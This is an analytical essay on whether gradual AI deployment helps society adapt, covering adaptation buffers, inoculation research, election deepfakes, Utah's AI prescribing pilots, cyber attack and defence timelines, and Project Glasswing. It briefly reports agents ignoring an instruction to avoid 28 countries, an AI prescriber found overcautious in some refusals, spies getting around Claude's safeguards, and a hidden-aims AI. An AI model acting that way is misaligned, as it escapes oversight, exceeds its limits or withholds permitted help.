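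Where a failure would be irreversible, developers need strong evidence before they take the next step, and OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's long-term aim is a "safety case", a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. By December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and audits in which people try to make a model misbehave. A developer that followed this approach would still learn from each release, but it would have to use what it learned to justify the next training run, and stop if it couldn't.

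## Does gradual exposure prepare society for stronger AI?

Even if developers learn a lot from each release, everyone else may still be unprepared for the next model. The case against a gap depends on the public learning too, so that people who encounter weak AI early cope better with strong AI later. Exposure could help people recognise a harm, such as a faked video. It could also push institutions to build procedures for handling it, or persuade voters and officials to take the risk seriously. Any of these effects can occur without the others. For example, voters may worry a lot about faked videos and still be unable to spot one.

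### What adapting involves

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't count, because that changes the capability. The paper describes harm as a chain of events in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Once the capability has spread, society can still avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy the damage.

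Suppose a group plans to publish an AI-made video of a candidate confessing to a crime. Avoidance makes publication harder or riskier, for example through criminal penalties for election interference or a rule that social media accounts must belong to real people. If the video comes out anyway, defence is meant to stop voters from believing it, through awareness campaigns, detection tools, and records of where genuine footage came from. If the video misleads voters, remedy can include an impartial investigation to restore some trust. In extreme cases, a government can rerun the election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done.

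Exposure alone does little to prepare society. Bernardi and colleagues note that pedestrian deaths fell partly because pedestrians became more careful, but also because of speed limits and safety campaigns. Societies took decades to act on smoking after most people understood its harm.

### How long the buffer lasts

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Toner calls the time available for this work the adaptation buffer. It runs from when a dangerous capability first appears to when it becomes widely available. Toner argues that building the most advanced model gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of ability rapidly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Keeping a fixed ability away from every criminal would therefore require increasingly intrusive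 surveillance and would become less effective over time.

Toner would rather use the delay to prepare. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies rework their security. Defenders can also use the newest models before attackers have them, as in Project Glasswing. None of these measures requires the public to have used the dangerous model.

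Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open-weight releases, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting a capability before it appears. If researchers forecast a capability four months before it first appears, and open-weight models match it six months after, defenders who trust the forecast have ten months to prepare instead of six. Secrecy shortens the buffer. Anthropic used Claude Mythos internally for six weeks before publishing its report on the model, and only people who knew about the model could use those weeks to prepare.

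Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so the buffer can last only about as long as such models take to catch up with closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates this lag for hacking. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks, including a 32-step break-in to a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the break-in it matched ones released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

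Other estimates are similar, but they don't show a steady narrowing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months as of October 2026, and The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research estimates it at about 5.7 months. On its index of general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, compared with about three in October 2025.

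In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. With a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would have matched those jumps between August and November, though AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether they will. Half a year is enough time to warn operators and repair widely used software, but probably not to replace old equipment in thousands of hospitals. Toner also accepts that the buffer could disappear if someone found a technique that suddenly made already-downloaded models much better at hacking.

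### Warnings work, then fade

In psychology, "inoculation" means exposing people to a weak form of manipulation and explaining how it works, to protect them against stronger manipulation later. Even a warning alone can help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), Americans chatted with an AI model that was trying to change their minds about a political question. Some first read a few sentences explaining that such models can sound confident while being wrong, and that someone can instruct them to persuade by presenting only one side.

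Across two experiments with 3,208 people, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 37 to 60). The reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale in an experiment on housing policy, and a little over 3 points in one covering 15 political questions. Telling people which side the model would argue for made no measurable difference. Their general trust in AI didn't fall significantly, so the warning seems to have made them warier of persuasion rather than of AI in general.

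Orchinik and Rand measured opinions only immediately after the chat. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) followed people for about a month. In one experiment, participants read a message that prepared them for false claims that climate scientists disagree about global warming. They then saw a misleading petition making that claim, either immediately or after a delay. The table gives the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. It also includes results for Bad News, a game in which players spread made-up misinformation to learn how the tricks work.

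| Intervention | At once | After 8–9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Text, repeated after about 8 days | – | – | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant |

The text lost about half its effect in eight days. Repeating it seemed to help, although the difference between one reading and two wasn't statistically significant. How much of the lesson people remembered was the best predictor of how long their resistance lasted. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports that the effects can last three months or more with brief reminders.

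*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that people have to experience AI's failures, because hearing about them gives weaker protection. The game comes closest to experience, but its effect faded faster than the text's. The two experiments covered different topics and measured different things, so they can't settle the question, but they don't support the argument.

Everyday exposure also lacks much of what makes inoculation work. Someone who scrolls past a convincing fake gets no explanation of the trick and may never find out it was fake. The fakes people notice are mostly clumsy ones, so they may learn to look for misshapen hands or odd lip movements, which better models no longer produce.

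### AI in two elections

The American elections of 2024 and 2026 exposed voters to AI on a large scale, but hardly gradually. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) identified at least $19.7 million of spending on AI-made ads in the 2026 campaign by late May. Political Wire's *The AI Attack-Ad Nightmare Is Coming True* (2026) gives the project's figure for 11 October as $137 million on 220 ads. Known spending therefore rose about sevenfold in under five months, which left voters little time to get used to such ads.

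These figures can't show whether voters got better at recognising fakes. The project found the ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own monitoring for deepfakes, so it missed any that nobody noticed. Ten days before the vote, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reported that the effect on the election was still unknown.

Exposure might also make people doubt everything, a worry experts expressed to Walker (2026) in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 political clips are fake, and voters believe 80 per cent of the fakes and 90 per cent of the genuine clips. If general suspicion lowers both rates by 20 percentage points, voters believe 10 fewer fakes but reject 190 more genuine clips. A politician caught on camera can exploit this suspicion by calling the recording a fake, which Bernardi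 and colleagues call the "liar's dividend". Getting better at spotting fakes means rejecting more of them without rejecting more genuine clips, so a study that shows people only fakes can't measure it.

State legislatures did respond. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* reports that by June 2026 more than 30 states had some law on AI-generated media in political advertising, most commonly one requiring a label. Congress has passed no equivalent, and enforcement of the state laws is slow. OPB (2026) reported in July that Oregon was testing its two-year-old disclosure law on videos by Jonathan Lockwood, a candidate who had already lost his primary.

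### Utah's prescribing pilots

Institutions can learn more from planned exposure. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes how oversight loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, reviews decisions for patients 101 to 500 afterwards, and then checks a weekly sample.

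Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the waiver lasts 12 months and covers only the service in the company's proposal. The agreement also bars Nolla from selling patients' data, presenting the waiver as the state's endorsement, or using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. The pilot includes all three kinds of adaptation that Bernardi and colleagues describe. The short list avoids the most dangerous uses, the physician's review defends against bad prescriptions, and the company's liability gives an injured patient a remedy.

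The number of patients limits how much Utah can learn. If the first 100 patients have no serious problem, the state can be 95 per cent confident only that such problems affect fewer than about 3 per cent of patients. If the first 500 have none, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. That is reasonable for a cream whose likely harm is irritated skin, but 500 patients without a serious problem would be very weak evidence that a drug does not kill one patient in 5,000.

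Utah had already let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician had to verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which physicians would check only a random sample of about 10 per cent. In the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When it declined to renew, physicians found it overly cautious 31 per cent of the time, so the company now knows where it might loosen the system. However, the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Utah has begun an independent review.

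The pilot also exposed a fault in the state's procedures, as Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April the board called for its immediate suspension. The pilot continued, and the AI office set up a joint working group with the board. This is good evidence that limited use can prompt institutions to build procedures they lack, in this case before an AI system was allowed to prescribe anything new.

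### Getting officials' attention

Americans already worry about AI. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a Marist survey from March 2026 in which 85 per cent expected AI-generated content to spread misinformation about the midterms. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May, only 10 per cent thought AI had a positive effect on society. But these polls don't compare the same people's views before and after an incident, so we can't tell from them whether exposure caused the worry. And someone who expects misleading ads may have no opinion on whether AI could help start a pandemic.

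Officials seem to react to demonstrations. According to AISI, the jump in AI hacking ability in April 2026 prompted international warnings, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to strengthen their defences. The public had no access to Claude Mythos Preview then, so test results were enough to cause alarm about that model. Two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, had already invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become able to find software flaws. A credible demonstration may therefore get officials' attention with much less risk than widespread use.

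Attention doesn't guarantee a sensible response, though. An article in Lawfare criticises the US government's review of AI releases as arbitrary, with unclear standards and contested legal authority. It adds that rules about deployment miss some of the most serious future risks, which may come from AI that companies use internally.

### When harmless exposure breeds complacency

Critics of the inoculation view think that a long run of harmless experience makes people careless. This can happen even to someone who reasons well. Suppose a user starts with no idea how often an AI assistant makes mistakes, so that every error rate seems equally likely. After *n* correct answers in a row, the user's estimate of the chance that the next one is wrong is 1/(*n* + 2). If checking an answer takes a minute and a missed mistake costs an hour, checking is worthwhile only while

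$$\frac{1}{n+2} > \frac{1}{60}$$

The user therefore stops checking after about 58 good answers, and from then on learns only about mistakes that are obvious without a check. This habit becomes dangerous when the conditions that justified it change, either because the user switches to a new model with different faults or because they start using the assistant for decisions that could kill someone.

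Bernardi and colleagues describe how a whole society could come to depend on AI. Institutions hand more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, and people tend to defer to automated advice (automation bias). The AI's work then becomes too complex for people to supervise, so they rely on other AI systems to audit it. Eventually they may lose the ability to take the decisions back, even if no single step felt harmful.

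People also pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson and colleagues, 2016, cited in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 2026) examined why the brain gets used to computer security warnings, and found that people paid more attention to warnings whose appearance kept changing. If every chatbot showed Orchinik and Rand's message before every conversation, the message would probably soon have much less effect than it did in their experiments.

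Researchers could test the two views against each other by planting errors in an AI system's answers and counting how many errors people catch. People with months of experience should catch more than beginners if exposure prepares people, and fewer if it makes them complacent, especially after a long run of correct answers. Researchers would have to randomly assign who gets the experience, since people who choose to use AI may already be more trusting. They should also include errors that older models don't make, because stronger AI will make unfamiliar ones.

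Utah could run a version of this test by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the samples that physicians check, with none ever reaching a patient. The 91 per cent agreement in the Doctronic pilot could mean that the system is good or that the physicians approve almost everything.

The existing evidence modestly supports the critics. In Orchinik and Rand's 2026 online studies, many participants had presumably used chatbots before. Even so, the opinions of participants who weren't warned that the AI might argue one side moved by about 8 points on average in the direction it argued. Some of that movement may not have been persuasion, because the AI usually argued against people's starting position and extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle. But if ordinary use had already taught people that a chatbot can argue one side, a warning of a few sentences should have made less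 difference. The programmers who overestimated how much an AI tool had helped them also had plenty of experience with it, but they weren't given measurements of their work as they went.

### Which harms teach in small doses

People can learn from a harm if it happens often, they notice it soon, they can tell what caused it, and they can recover from it. Phishing emails, clumsy deepfakes and faulty code usually meet these conditions. Even then, a procedure is likely to stay useful longer than skill at spotting fakes. Suppose a company loses money to a forged email and starts confirming every large payment by calling a number it already has. A better model can write an email without the spelling mistakes that employees have learned to look for, but the call still protects the company.

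People don't learn this way from harms they don't notice. Someone persuaded by a chatbot may believe they reached the conclusion alone, and a doctor who is slowly losing a skill may notice only when the AI system fails. Small harms of this kind can leave people less able to resist larger ones. Regular measurement can help, such as testing doctors without the AI or comparing the opinions of people who have and haven't used a chatbot.

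A pandemic started with AI's help has no small version that would be safe to learn from. Drills, stockpiles and DNA screening have to be in place before the first attack, and the adaptation buffer is the time to prepare them. A misaligned AI that hides its aims is even harder to prepare for, because its early good behaviour would encourage people to trust it. Toner limits the argument for adaptation buffers to misuse. People have long experience with the misuse of powerful tools but none with machines more capable than themselves, and Toner is much less confident that adapting over time would work against such machines.

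## Do attackers take up AI faster than the institutions they attack?

An adaptation buffer protects people only if defenders use the time better than attackers do. Attackers have a head start because they can skip the slow process of organisational adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Slow adoption of AI keeps risk low only where harm grows with the number of users, as it roughly does with bad advice from chatbots. But one small criminal group can attack hundreds of organisations, so most firms could face attackers who use AI while only a few per cent of firms use it seriously themselves. In that case, slow adoption may add to the danger, because more firms would still have defences built for slower attackers.

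### Why a hospital is slower than a criminal group

Suppose a hospital and a criminal group learn on the same day that a new model is good at finding weaknesses in software. The criminals can try it that evening. The hospital first has to approve running the model on systems that hold patients' records, find room in its budget, and negotiate a contract that its lawyers will sign.

The criminals can also use a less reliable tool, since a false alarm wastes only an hour of their time. If the hospital's tool shuts down a machine on a ward by mistake, it could hurt a patient and the hospital would be liable, so the hospital has good reason to test the tool for months. Some of its equipment may also be so old that the manufacturer no longer fixes the software, and the hospital would have to replace that equipment to get rid of a flaw.

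The hospital also has to install every important repair, because the criminals need only one that it missed. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that the typical organisation had 50 per cent more critical flaws to repair than a year earlier. CyberScoop puts the earlier number at 11, which implies about 16 now. If a hospital has a 95 per cent chance of repairing each flaw in time, independently of the others, its chance of missing at least one rises from 43 per cent with 11 flaws to 56 per cent with 16.

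Attackers have taken up AI quickly, though mostly to save work on things they could already do. In Verizon's data, which end in November 2025, the median attacker used AI for help with 15 known techniques, and a few used it for 40 or 50. When attackers wrote malicious software with AI, typically 55 known examples already did the same job. Fewer than 2.5 per cent of cases involved a technique with at most one known example. Defenders already know how to deal with most of these techniques, but they need the staff to do it.

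An institution's employees can adopt AI quickly too, with or without permission. Verizon reports that 45 per cent of employees regularly used AI on work devices, up from 15 per cent a year earlier, and that 67 per cent of users did so through accounts their employer didn't control. Such use does little to improve an institution's defences. Verizon found that when employees broke company rules by sending material to outside AI services, they most often sent source code, which firms usually want to keep private.

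### What defenders have that attackers lack

A company that writes software can examine the source code, while an outsider often sees only the finished program. The company can also test the program before selling it, and customers never have to patch the flaws it fixes before release. Large companies have more money than most criminals and can get lawful access to the best models before the public does.

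These advantages have mattered before. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools for finding flaws have outperformed people for years, and that anyone can download them. Defenders still benefited greatly from these tools, because they paid for much of the development and had deeper access to the systems they were testing. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that such transitions are painless. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

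The first figures on AI-discovered flaws are fairly encouraging. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, counts 1,061 published flaws found with AI tools and reports evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent. The comparable ratio for all flaws was 1.4 per cent. A VulnCheck researcher, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, thinks the strongest models have so far been more useful for strengthening software than for attacking it. However, many of these flaws had been public for a few months at most, so attackers may still exploit more of them.

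Most of these advantages belong to the companies that write software, and a school that only runs it has none of them. The school may be worse off for a while when software companies get better at finding flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Each disclosure may mean another fix for the school to install, and attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw in the old version. Most of the increase may be still to come, since only 126 of more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing had become published flaws when VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) appeared.

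### Days to attack and days to repair

Whether attackers are faster than defenders depends on what one counts. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimate of attackers' speed from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. VulnCheck measures that speed differently. Verizon studied repairs at more than 13,000 organisations. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a repair figure that the credit-rating agency Moody's took from data on flaws disclosed over two years. All four figures concern flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

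| Who measured it | What it measures | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Mean time from the release of a repair to the first attack, 2025 | −7 |
| VulnCheck | Median time from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited, first half of 2026 | 80 |
| Verizon | Median time to complete a repair, 2025 | 43 |
| Moody's | Median time from disclosure to repair, data from February 2026 | 87 |

Mandiant's negative number means that attacks began, on average, a week before a patch existed. In 2018, they began an average of 63 days after a patch's release, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. But a few flaws that attackers used secretly for a long time can greatly lower a mean. If attackers first exploited five flaws at −300, −5, 80, 90 and 100 days relative to the patch's release, the mean would be −7 and the median 80, so the first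 two figures in the table are compatible.

An organisation that repairs its flaws in 43 days will often finish too late, even though the median time to exploitation is 80 days, because the times vary so much. In VulnCheck's count of 495 flaws, attackers had exploited 23 per cent on or before the day of publication and another 15 per cent within about a month, so the organisation would have been too late in nearly four cases in ten. The share could be higher. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a much faster figure from another security company, Rapid7, for the third quarter of 2026, though the two companies probably count different sets of flaws.

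Verizon's median of 43 days also understates how long defenders take, because it presumably leaves out repairs that nobody finished. Organisations had fully repaired only 26 per cent of known exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. IT Brief New Zealand's *Qualys warns attackers exploit flaws before disclosure* (2026) reports a study by Qualys, a security company that sells tools for this work. The study found that organisations closed 6.5 times as many flaws a year by the end of a four-year period as at the start, but still fell further behind.

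AI can't be the main reason for all of this. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that Verizon's data predate the surge in attackers' use of AI to research flaws. More recent figures suggest that AI may be making a difference in attacks on flaws that are already public. Between 2025 and the first half of 2026, the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by publication day fell from 29 to 23 per cent, while the median time to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploited flaws (141 by the end of August, against 127 in all of 2025) to faster attacks on already public flaws. Repairing flaws quickly can prevent these attacks, but not attacks that use flaws only the attacker knows about.

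One flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust illustrates what these delays mean for a single organisation. A security company's AI agent found the flaw without human direction. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven. The exposure of an organisation that uses the software is

$$\text{days exposed} = \text{days until repair} - \text{days until the first attack}$$

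An organisation that learned of the flaw on the day of disclosure and took Verizon's median of 43 days to fix it would be exposed for 39 days, because attackers needed only four. With Moody's median of 87 days, it would be exposed for 83. If attackers had needed 30 days, the 43-day organisation would have been exposed for only 13, so faster attackers can triple an organisation's exposure even if it fixes flaws as quickly as before. To avoid exposure, that organisation would have to fix the flaw within four days, more than ten times as fast. Attackers may never try a particular exposed organisation, but cheap automated attacks make it less likely that a small one will escape notice.

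### Four attacks and their outcomes

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that spies had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to carry out major stages of a large espionage campaign, after getting around the model's safeguards. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which tried to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few. Some of the passwords Claude reported obtaining didn't work, which slowed the spies but didn't stop them. Because the model ran on Anthropic's own servers, the company could see the activity, and it banned the accounts.

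*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an essay published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes a campaign at the end of August 2026 in which one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management software. The software's flaws had been public for four days. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks on the internet, eventually counted 395 compromised organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The campaign continued even though the agents ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries. A hospital would probably withdraw a tool that ignored its limits in this way.

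The August attack is the clearest evidence here that an attacker can use AI at scale before institutions react, although the number of compromised organisations doesn't measure how much damage each one suffered. Moody's argued in October that high computing costs and restricted access to the strongest models still limited large campaigns, but that these barriers were probably temporary. The August attacker used a cheap model that anyone could download, so neither barrier was much of an obstacle to this kind of attack. Moody's also expects cheaper attacks to make smaller organisations worth attacking, which fits the number of schools among the victims.

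The PHP flaws of October 2026 caused far more alarm and, as far as anyone has reported, far less harm. PHP is a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) recounts that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs weren't fixed because nobody knew how to exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif found a way to exploit them, with some help from AI, and reported it to the foundation that maintains PHP.

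*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell vulnerability to 17 October, four days before the patch. According to *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026), by 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts and Japanese banks had gone offline, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said no attempt had yet worked. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that researchers had set up to watch them, but there were no reports of mass attacks on real sites (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). According to a November headline, the exploit "ravages servers" (Ferreira, 2026, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*), but this doesn't fit the other accounts.

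The warning may have prevented a disaster by getting people to install the fix, or the flaws may have been too hard to exploit. The security analyst Sanabria leaned towards the second explanation in late October. The public attack programs didn't seem to work, and the two teams known to have working ones hadn't released them. In December, Irei was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether security staff had overreacted. The episode is therefore weak evidence that institutions can keep up, and better evidence that AI can make a flaw dangerous years after someone reasonably decided to leave it alone. Most large institutions have a long list of such decisions, and few have set aside staff to review them. Arghire adds that many servers run outdated versions of PHP, so some exposure remains.

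The largest theft of the year exploited an AI tool that the victim had already adopted, so slower adoption would have left the attackers one fewer way in. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in November. Binance's investigation, described in Futurism, found that the thieves had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked the company's AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the hijacking was the only new element, and that the thieves' other steps needed no AI.

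These cases suggest that the balance is shifting towards attackers, though from a low starting point. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and attributed most successful break-ins to ordinary human and organisational failures. By November 2026, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) described attackers moving to autonomous methods. It also promotes Google's AI defence product, so the company has an interest in raising alarm.

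### When better AI leads a firm to use less of it

The Binance theft makes it easier to see why a careful firm might hold back. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* works out when it should. Let *C* be the capability of the AI, *D* how widely the firm deploys it, *S* what the firm spends on security, *R* how ready its staff and procedures are, and *L* how costly breaches are in its industry. The firm chooses *D* and *S* to maximise

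$$\text{profit} = (C+R)\,D-\frac{D^2}{2}-\frac{D}{D+S}\,L\,D\,C-S$$

The first term is the gain from using AI, and the second subtracts the cost of reorganising work around it, which grows faster as deployment widens. The third is the expected loss from breaches, where the fraction is the chance that an attack succeeds and *LDC* is the damage if it does. Damage rises with capability because firms in the model give better AI more authority than their controls can handle.

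When *LC* is greater than 1, it pays the firm to buy extra security. If it does so in the best way, security spending and expected losses together come to *D*(2√(*LC*) − 1). The most profitable level of deployment is then

$$D^{*} = C + R + 1 - 2\sqrt{LC}$$

Better AI directly raises the first term, but it also raises the last term, which grows faster while *C* is smaller than *L*. Where breaches do enough damage (*L* above 1), improvements in AI therefore reduce deployment until *C* equals *L* and increase it after that.

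The paper sets *L* from IBM's figures for the average cost of a data breach, with the global average of $4.88 million counted as 1. Healthcare, at $9.77 million, is 2, and retail, at $3.48 million, is 0.71. With *R* at 2, the best deployment in healthcare falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, and recovers to 1.68 only when capability reaches 5. In retail it rises throughout, from 2.15 to 4.23. In the model, hospitals and banks offered an upgrade from a capability of 0.5 to 2 would keep the old system, while retailers would take the new one. The scale for capability is arbitrary, so we can't tell from these numbers whether any real hospital is at the point where it should respond to better AI by using less of it.

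On this account, slow adoption in hospitals is partly a sensible response to weak controls. Hospitals may even be adopting AI faster than is good for society, because a breach also harms patients and partner organisations, and the hospital doesn't pay for all of that damage.

However, the model covers only the risk that a firm's own AI adds, and treats all its other risks as fixed. If attackers' AI improves whatever the hospital does, the hospital can't make itself safe by waiting to adopt AI, and it may need AI to find its flaws before the attackers do. Adopting AI and waiting are then both dangerous for the hospital, whereas the criminals have no patients to protect and gain from almost every improvement.

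The paper's solution is to separate capability from authority by giving each AI system only the data and powers its task requires. If more capable models didn't get more authority, their capability would never be a reason to deploy less AI. But in a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey that the paper cites, 74 per cent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed, and only 22 per cent applied their access rules consistently.

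### Fraud and biology

Fraud doesn't depend on a flaw that a software company can repair. A fraudster has to win someone's trust and then get the money past a bank, and AI helps much more with the first step than with the second. Criminals have already moved towards direct conversation. Voice phishing, in which a caller tricks an employee, started 11 per cent of the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, while email phishing had fallen to 6 per cent. In Verizon's simulated attacks, the typical success rate was 40 per cent higher by phone call or text message than by email. An institution can respond fairly quickly, because a rule about confirming payments needs no new equipment, but it still has to get every employee to follow the rule, even when they are busy.

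A would-be bioterrorist faces practical obstacles that a hacker doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor note that an attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that written instructions don't convey. AI may remove some barriers to information, but these other obstacles would still slow attackers down, and governments can add to the delay by tracking dangerous materials and screening DNA orders. The extra time matters more here than in computing, because a software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, while there is no equivalent fix for people who are already infected.

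## Can defensive and beneficial uses be brought in first?

If criminals can start using a new model in an evening and hospitals need years, slowing AI for everyone may leave hospitals just as far behind. Some researchers and AI companies would rather change the order in which uses spread, so that defenders get a capability before attackers do. The largest trial of this idea began in April 2026 in software security, where defenders with early access found flaws much faster than people could fix them.

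### Order instead of speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He doubted that anyone could permanently block a technology with large commercial value, but thought funders and governments could influence which of two technologies came first. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons in place before many states could build them.

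Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed this into a principle for funders and regulators in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They describe three ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. It can make the risky technology safer, defend people against the harm, or offer the same benefits in a different way, as wind power does in place of coal.

Suppose attackers will be able to use a capability in 12 months and defenders will be ready for it in 18. Defenders are exposed for six months. Delaying both by a year leaves them exposed for just as long, but bringing the defence forward by eight months removes the exposure. A general delay helps only if defenders keep preparing while attackers have to wait.

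Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, named his version "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants to speed up the development of protections against physical attack, disease, hacking and manipulation. The "d" also stands for decentralisation, because he distrusts plans that let a small group decide who may hold a powerful technology.

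That conflicts with the AI companies' approach. A vaccine is mostly useful for defence, so a government can fund it and let anyone have it. A model that finds software flaws is equally useful to attackers and defenders, so its developer can bring in defensive uses first only by choosing who gets the model first.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose to bring in defensive uses first when it held Claude Mythos Preview back from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

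Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing on 2 June, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also had access. In October Anthropic moved the members into a broader programme for verified security workers, ending Glasswing's six months as a separate group.

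The model found flaws that people and older tools had missed for decades. One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), states that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity ("serious" flaws from here on) in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Most of the partners' results remain unpublished, because details of an unrepaired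 flaw would help attackers.

### Why so few open-source flaws were repaired

Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. It flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. By 22 May, people, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They judged 1,587 to be valid and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. The 530 apparently included 175 that nobody had checked first.

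A model can search a thousand projects at once, but a person has to reproduce each flaw it finds, judge how bad it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. The maintainer then has to design a repair that doesn't break anything else. Many maintainers were already struggling to keep up with worthless AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

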